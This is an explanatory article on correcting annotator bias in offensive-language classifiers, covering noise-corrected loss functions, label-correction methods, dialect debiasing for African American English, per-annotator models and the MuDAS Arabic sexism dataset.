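A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get further from the labels. If developers know how often annotators make each kind of error, they can change the loss so that the effect of the wrong labels cancels out on average. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) credits a well-known version of this correction to Natarajan and others. Wang and colleagues extended it to error rates that differ between groups.

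Let ℓ(offensive) be the ordinary loss when the label is "offensive", and ℓ(inoffensive) the ordinary loss when it is "inoffensive". The corrected loss for a post from group *g* is:

- if its label is "offensive": [(1 − a_g) × ℓ(offensive) − b_g × ℓ(inoffensive)] / (1 − a_g − b_g)
- if its label is "inoffensive": [(1 − b_g) × ℓ(inoffensive) − a_g × ℓ(offensive)] / (1 − a_g − b_g)

Take the group from the earlier example with 900 harmless and 100 offensive posts, where a = 20% and b = 10%. The simplest ordinary loss is 1 for a prediction that contradicts the label and 0 for one that matches it. The corrected loss is then:

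| Label in the dataset | Classifier flags the post | Classifier doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" | −1/7 | 8/7 |
| "Inoffensive" | 9/7 | −2/7 |

Suppose a classifier rightly flags none of the 900 harmless posts. The ordinary loss counts 180 mistakes, one for each harmless post labelled "offensive". The corrected loss is 180 × 8/7 − 720 × 2/7 = 0, the same as with perfect labels. If the classifier instead flags all 900, the corrected loss is 720 × 9/7 − 180 × 1/7 = 900, which is the true number of mistakes. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) proves that the correction works on average for any number of categories.

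But the negative values are a weakness. A classifier that memorised every label in this group would have a corrected loss of about −247, lower than the 0 of a classifier that is always right, even though it would make 190 real mistakes. The errors cancel only if the classifier responds to what a post contains rather than memorising each post's label. *SIGUA* (2018) warns that flexible models such as deep neural networks can overfit for this reason. It describes a version of the loss that can't fall below zero, but adds that this may not give the best results.

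### The effect of wrong estimates

Developers can estimate a and b from an audit sample that fluent speakers have relabelled. The next table shows what happens in the same group if the estimate of b is right but the estimate of a may not be. It gives the true probability of being offensive at which the classifier starts to flag a post:

| Estimate of a (true value 20%) | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off of 0.2 |
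|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.31 |

If the estimate is too low, the classifier still flags the group's posts on too little evidence. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, an estimate of 10% doesn't help, because correcting for equal error rates doesn't change that cut-off. An estimate that is too high makes the classifier miss more real abuse.

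Errors in b matter too, and audits estimate b less precisely. Two extra offensive posts among 100 labelled "inoffensive" could raise the estimate of b from about 10% to 20%. The classifier would then flag posts at 0.43 again, which undoes the correction.

Wang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the extra loss is at most proportional to the error in the estimates. They also tested the correction on census records from the Adult dataset after adding different errors to women's and men's labels. Every classifier in this comparison also had a fairness constraint:

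| Training | Accuracy | Largest gap between women and men in true or false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 83.8% | 0.5 points |
| Labels with added errors | 76.1% | 8.4 points |
| Corrected loss, true error rates | 81.2% | 1.5 points |
| Corrected loss, estimated error rates | 76.0% | 1.4 points |

The correction with estimated rates removed most of the unfairness but recovered none of the lost accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the original labels, without adding any errors, accuracy fell to 77.0% and the gap grew to 3.5 points. Correcting labels that are already good can therefore do harm. Correcting a small dataset can also do harm. On 1,000 credit records with added errors, the gap grew from 2.7 to 11.8 points even though the researchers used the true rates.

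They estimated the rates without relabelling anything, by training a classifier on the faulty labels and looking for cases where it confidently predicted a different label. This would probably fail for a misreading that most annotators share, because the classifier would learn the misreading and predict the same wrong label.

A single error rate for each group is also too crude when annotators misread particular expressions. In the earlier example of a misleading expression, a majority vote of three outsiders mislabelled 78% of the harmless posts that contained it, but 41% of harmless posts overall. If developers correct for the average, the classifier still gives harmless posts with the expression a probability of over 60% of being offensive, and flags them all. A separate error rate for those posts would solve this, but developers would need to relabel a sample of posts for each misleading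 expression.

### Software that guesses which labels are wrong

Software can also find and change the labels that look wrong. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, compared six such methods. They took nine standard datasets, chose one feature in each to define a "protected" group, and changed labels at random in ways that depended on the group. They then applied each method and trained a simple classifier on the result.

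The method that restored the most original labels ranked labels by how decisively a set of models voted against them, but a classifier trained on its output was hardly fairer than one trained on the faulty labels. Evidently, a method that restores many labels overall may not restore the ones that cause the disparity.

A method that grouped similar cases and favoured each group's most common label reduced the disparity most, but made the classifier much less accurate. The disparity can be small because the false positive rate is high for both groups of speakers. The best compromise was a hybrid method that changed a doubtful label only when two very different models predicted the same new label.

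None of the nine datasets consisted of labelled posts, and the researchers had inserted the errors at random within each group. All six methods look for labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. If outsiders have labelled nearly every friendly use of an expression "offensive", the few correct labels will look like mistakes because they don't fit the pattern set by the wrong ones.

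### Making classifiers less dependent on dialect

Between 2020 and 2024, several teams left the labels mostly alone and tried to weaken the link that classifiers learn between AAE and abuse. The table gives their main results, with the original labels treated as correct:

| Method | Training data | False positive rate on AAE | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2020) | Founta | 20.9% → 17.7% | Accuracy 81.2% → 80.3% |
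| Adversarial training (2020) | Davidson | 38.3% → 42.6% | Accuracy 91.9% → 90.7% |
| Training against a dialect-only model (2021) | Founta | 16.8% → 16.1% | F-score 0.923 → 0.923 |
| Filtering (2021) | Founta | 16.8% → 13.7% | F-score 0.923 → 0.926 |
| Automatic relabelling (2021) | Founta | 16.8% → 12.7% | F-score 0.923 → 0.916 |
| Dialect as a second task (2024) | Social Bias Inference Corpus | 37.2% → 35.4% | F-score 0.875 → 0.875 |

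The adversarial method comes from *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020). An encoder turns each tweet into a set of numbers, from which a classifier predicts abuse. A second network, the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in AAE. Training alternates between improving the adversary and changing the encoder so that the classifier can still predict abuse but the adversary does no better than chance.

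The encoder never hid the dialect completely. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most 10 percentage points, and when training went on too long, the abuse classifier's accuracy collapsed as well. This would be expected if many of the words that reveal AAE also predict an "abusive" label.

The increase of 4.3 percentage points on the Davidson data amounts to about two tweets, because only 49 AAE tweets in the test set lacked a toxic label. On a much larger test of 20,000 AAE tweets that Xia and colleagues assumed to be harmless, the false positive rate still rose slightly with the Davidson data, from 23.7% to 24.3%, but fell with the Founta data, from 16.4% to 14.3%. A likely reason the method didn't help with the Davidson data is that the dataset gives a classifier few examples of harmless AAE to learn from. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble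 Framework* reports that 98% of its AAE tweets are labelled toxic.

Zhou and colleagues tried other methods on the Founta data. In one, they trained the main classifier together with a small model that saw only the tweet's estimated dialect, then discarded the small model. The small model was meant to learn the link between dialect and label so that the main classifier would be less likely to, but this made little difference. Filtering the training data worked better. They kept only the third of the tweets whose labels a classifier found hardest to predict, on the theory that a classifier learns shortcuts from the easy ones. Keeping a random third instead gave almost no improvement.

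They also trained a classifier to rely less on swear words. Its false positive rate on tweets with swear words fell from 65% to 44%, but its overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Some of that loss may not be real, because the test labels came from the same annotators.

### Relabelling with a translation

Zhou and colleagues achieved their largest reduction in bias by changing labels. They had the language model GPT-3 translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into White-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to "non-toxic". One tweet warned a friend not to be mad "if I forget about yo ass", which GPT-3 translated as "if I forget about you".

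The procedure changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 may have been wrong. GPT-3 can soften an insult as easily as it can clarify a joke, and the procedure only removed toxic labels, so some of the improvement may be leniency towards AAE in general.

Even so, relabelling also did best on tweets by people who had reported their own race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of African Americans' tweets and 7.2% of white people's. After relabelling, the figures were 10.6% and 6.9%. Filtering lowered both groups' rates but left the gap about the same.

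Zhou and colleagues presented the translations only as a demonstration and strongly advised against using them in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on few varieties of AAE. They recommended recruiting AAE speakers instead. These speakers needn't relabel everything. In the group with 1,000 posts, fluent speakers could find all 180 false positives by checking only the 270 posts labelled "offensive". The speakers should also see some posts labelled "inoffensive", without being told which are which, or they may come to expect that every label they check is too harsh.

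### Teaching a classifier the dialect

In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) took the opposite approach to Xia and colleagues by training a classifier to recognise AAE as well as offensiveness. They hoped it would learn to tell features of the dialect from signs of abuse. Their corpus of about 45,000 online posts had no dialect labels, so they added them with a separate AAE detector.

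The false positive rate for offensiveness fell by about two percentage points on AAE posts and hardly changed on other posts. Another version did better without being trained to predict dialect. It predicted five things about each post together, including whether the post was lewd, whether any offence was intentional and whether it targeted a group. Its false positive rate on AAE posts was 33.1%, and adding the dialect task raised this to 35.3%. The rate on other posts was still much lower, at 18% to 19%.

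Spliethöver and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on unbiased labels. A classifier that recognises AAE can learn that a word is friendly in that dialect only if annotators labelled it as friendly. If they labelled it offensive, recognising the dialect could help the classifier reproduce their errors.

### Learning from each annotator separately

More recent research has focused on datasets that keep each annotator's label. These datasets preserve a fluent speaker's reading of a text even when that speaker was outvoted and the majority label doesn't reflect it.

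*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes a model with a shared encoder and a separate output for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. The model can predict how each annotator would have labelled a post they never saw. On seven tasks, it matched or outperformed the baseline models. Disagreement between its outputs also reflected disagreement between the annotators better than the usual measures of model uncertainty did.

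For dialect bias, the benefit depends on how developers combine the outputs. In a majority vote, two simulated outsiders can outvote a simulated insider, just as the real ones did. For posts in the dialect, developers should rely on the simulated insider's output, provided that the real insider labelled enough posts for the model to learn from.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers make this choice openly. A developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example eight fluent AAE speakers and four others. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would label the post, and combines the results into a verdict. Users of the classifier can then see whose judgement it represents and object to the choice.

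But the quality of a jury depends on what the dataset records about its members. If it records race and not fluency, choosing jurors by race has the same problem as recruiting annotators by race. A small pool also limits the jury. If only three annotators were fluent, the eight seats would represent three people's views, however many juries the system drew. According to Xu and Jurgens, the evidence that demographic information improves such models is mixed.

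*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree, without using information about their backgrounds, and trains one output for each group. This gave better predictions than using majority labels or training one output per annotator, and it took less computation than training one per annotator. Fluent speakers might end up in their own group even if nobody had recorded who they were, but the labels wouldn't show which group understood the dialect.

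If the annotators' groups are known, the NUTMEG model by Ivey and colleagues can estimate a separate correct label for each group. In their simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, and were about as accurate for the minority as for the majority. This would help a project avoid dismissing annotators who speak the dialect as careless.

### MuDAS: three dialects and nine annotators

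The most detailed recent test for Arabic is MuDAS, which Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) present in *What Majority Labels Hide*. It contains 6,731 YouTube comments: 2,257 in Saudi Arabic, 2,149 in Egyptian and 2,325 in Moroccan. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. Annotators had to be citizens of the dialect's country who were born and lived there. They also judged whether each comment was in their dialect, and the researchers removed comments that fewer than two of the three recognised as their own dialect.

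All nine annotators answered at least 95% of the hidden test questions correctly, yet the three agreed on only 66% of the comments. The Moroccan annotators differed most, with one labelling 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. Since the test questions were clear cases, the annotators probably had different standards for the unclear ones.

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models in three ways. Hard labels are the majority's. Soft labels record the split, so a comment that two of three annotators called sexist has a target of two thirds. The third version has one output per annotator. The table averages the results for both models and all three dialects. The F-score here is the average for the "sexist" and "not sexist" categories:

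| Training labels | F-score against the majority | Average error in the predicted share of "sexist" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.751 | 25 percentage points |
| Soft | 0.751 | 24 |
| One output per annotator | 0.755 | 24 |

Soft labels mostly shifted errors from contested comments, where the annotators had disagreed, to unanimous ones. Each model was tested on the three dialects separately and then together, which gave eight comparisons in total. Soft labels brought predictions on contested comments closer to the annotators' labels in seven comparisons, but made predictions on unanimous comments worse in six. Both changes would follow if the models had become less certain about everything. None of the models reliably identified contested comments, so a platform couldn't depend on them to send difficult cases to human reviewers.

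The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, giving it the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples. It scored 0.799 on the combined test set, slightly above the 0.771 of the better model trained on hard labels, but it made different mistakes. In 89 cases it called a comment sexist when the majority and both trained models did not. Of these, 35 were religious advice or advice about modesty, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 "not sexist". The trained models seem to have learned a local standard from the labels that the definition didn't convey. (They missed more of the implicit sexism, however.)

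Keleg and colleagues found that annotators often disagree more about strongly dialectal texts. In MuDAS, however, comments with a higher ALDi score were not significantly more likely to be contested within any of the three dialects. If unfamiliarity causes the extra disagreement, it should disappear when every annotator is a native speaker, as it did here. But this result comes from one task and nine annotators, and four of the twelve datasets that Keleg and colleagues examined for labels other than dialect also showed no clear decline in agreement as dialectness increased.

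MuDAS can't show whether native speakers label more accurately than outsiders, because no outsider labelled any of the comments. It also can't show whether Egyptians judge sexism differently from Moroccans, because the two groups read different comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have annotators from the other two dialects label some of the comments in each dialect, which would make the groups' labels directly comparable.

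### What the labels can't supply

None of these methods can determine from the texts and the outsiders' labels alone whether the labels are biased. In the earlier example, the outsiders could have applied 270 "offensive" labels because they misread many harmless posts or because the group's posts really were more offensive. A program given only this data must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

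Keeping every annotator's label doesn't help if none of the annotators knew the dialect, because there is no correct minority reading to recover. The missing knowledge has to come from another source. Zhou and colleagues used a language model's translations, which somebody who knows AAE would have to check. Loss correction uses a relabelled sample. If the people relabelling it don't know the dialect either, they will probably repeat the original misreadings and conclude that the labels were right.
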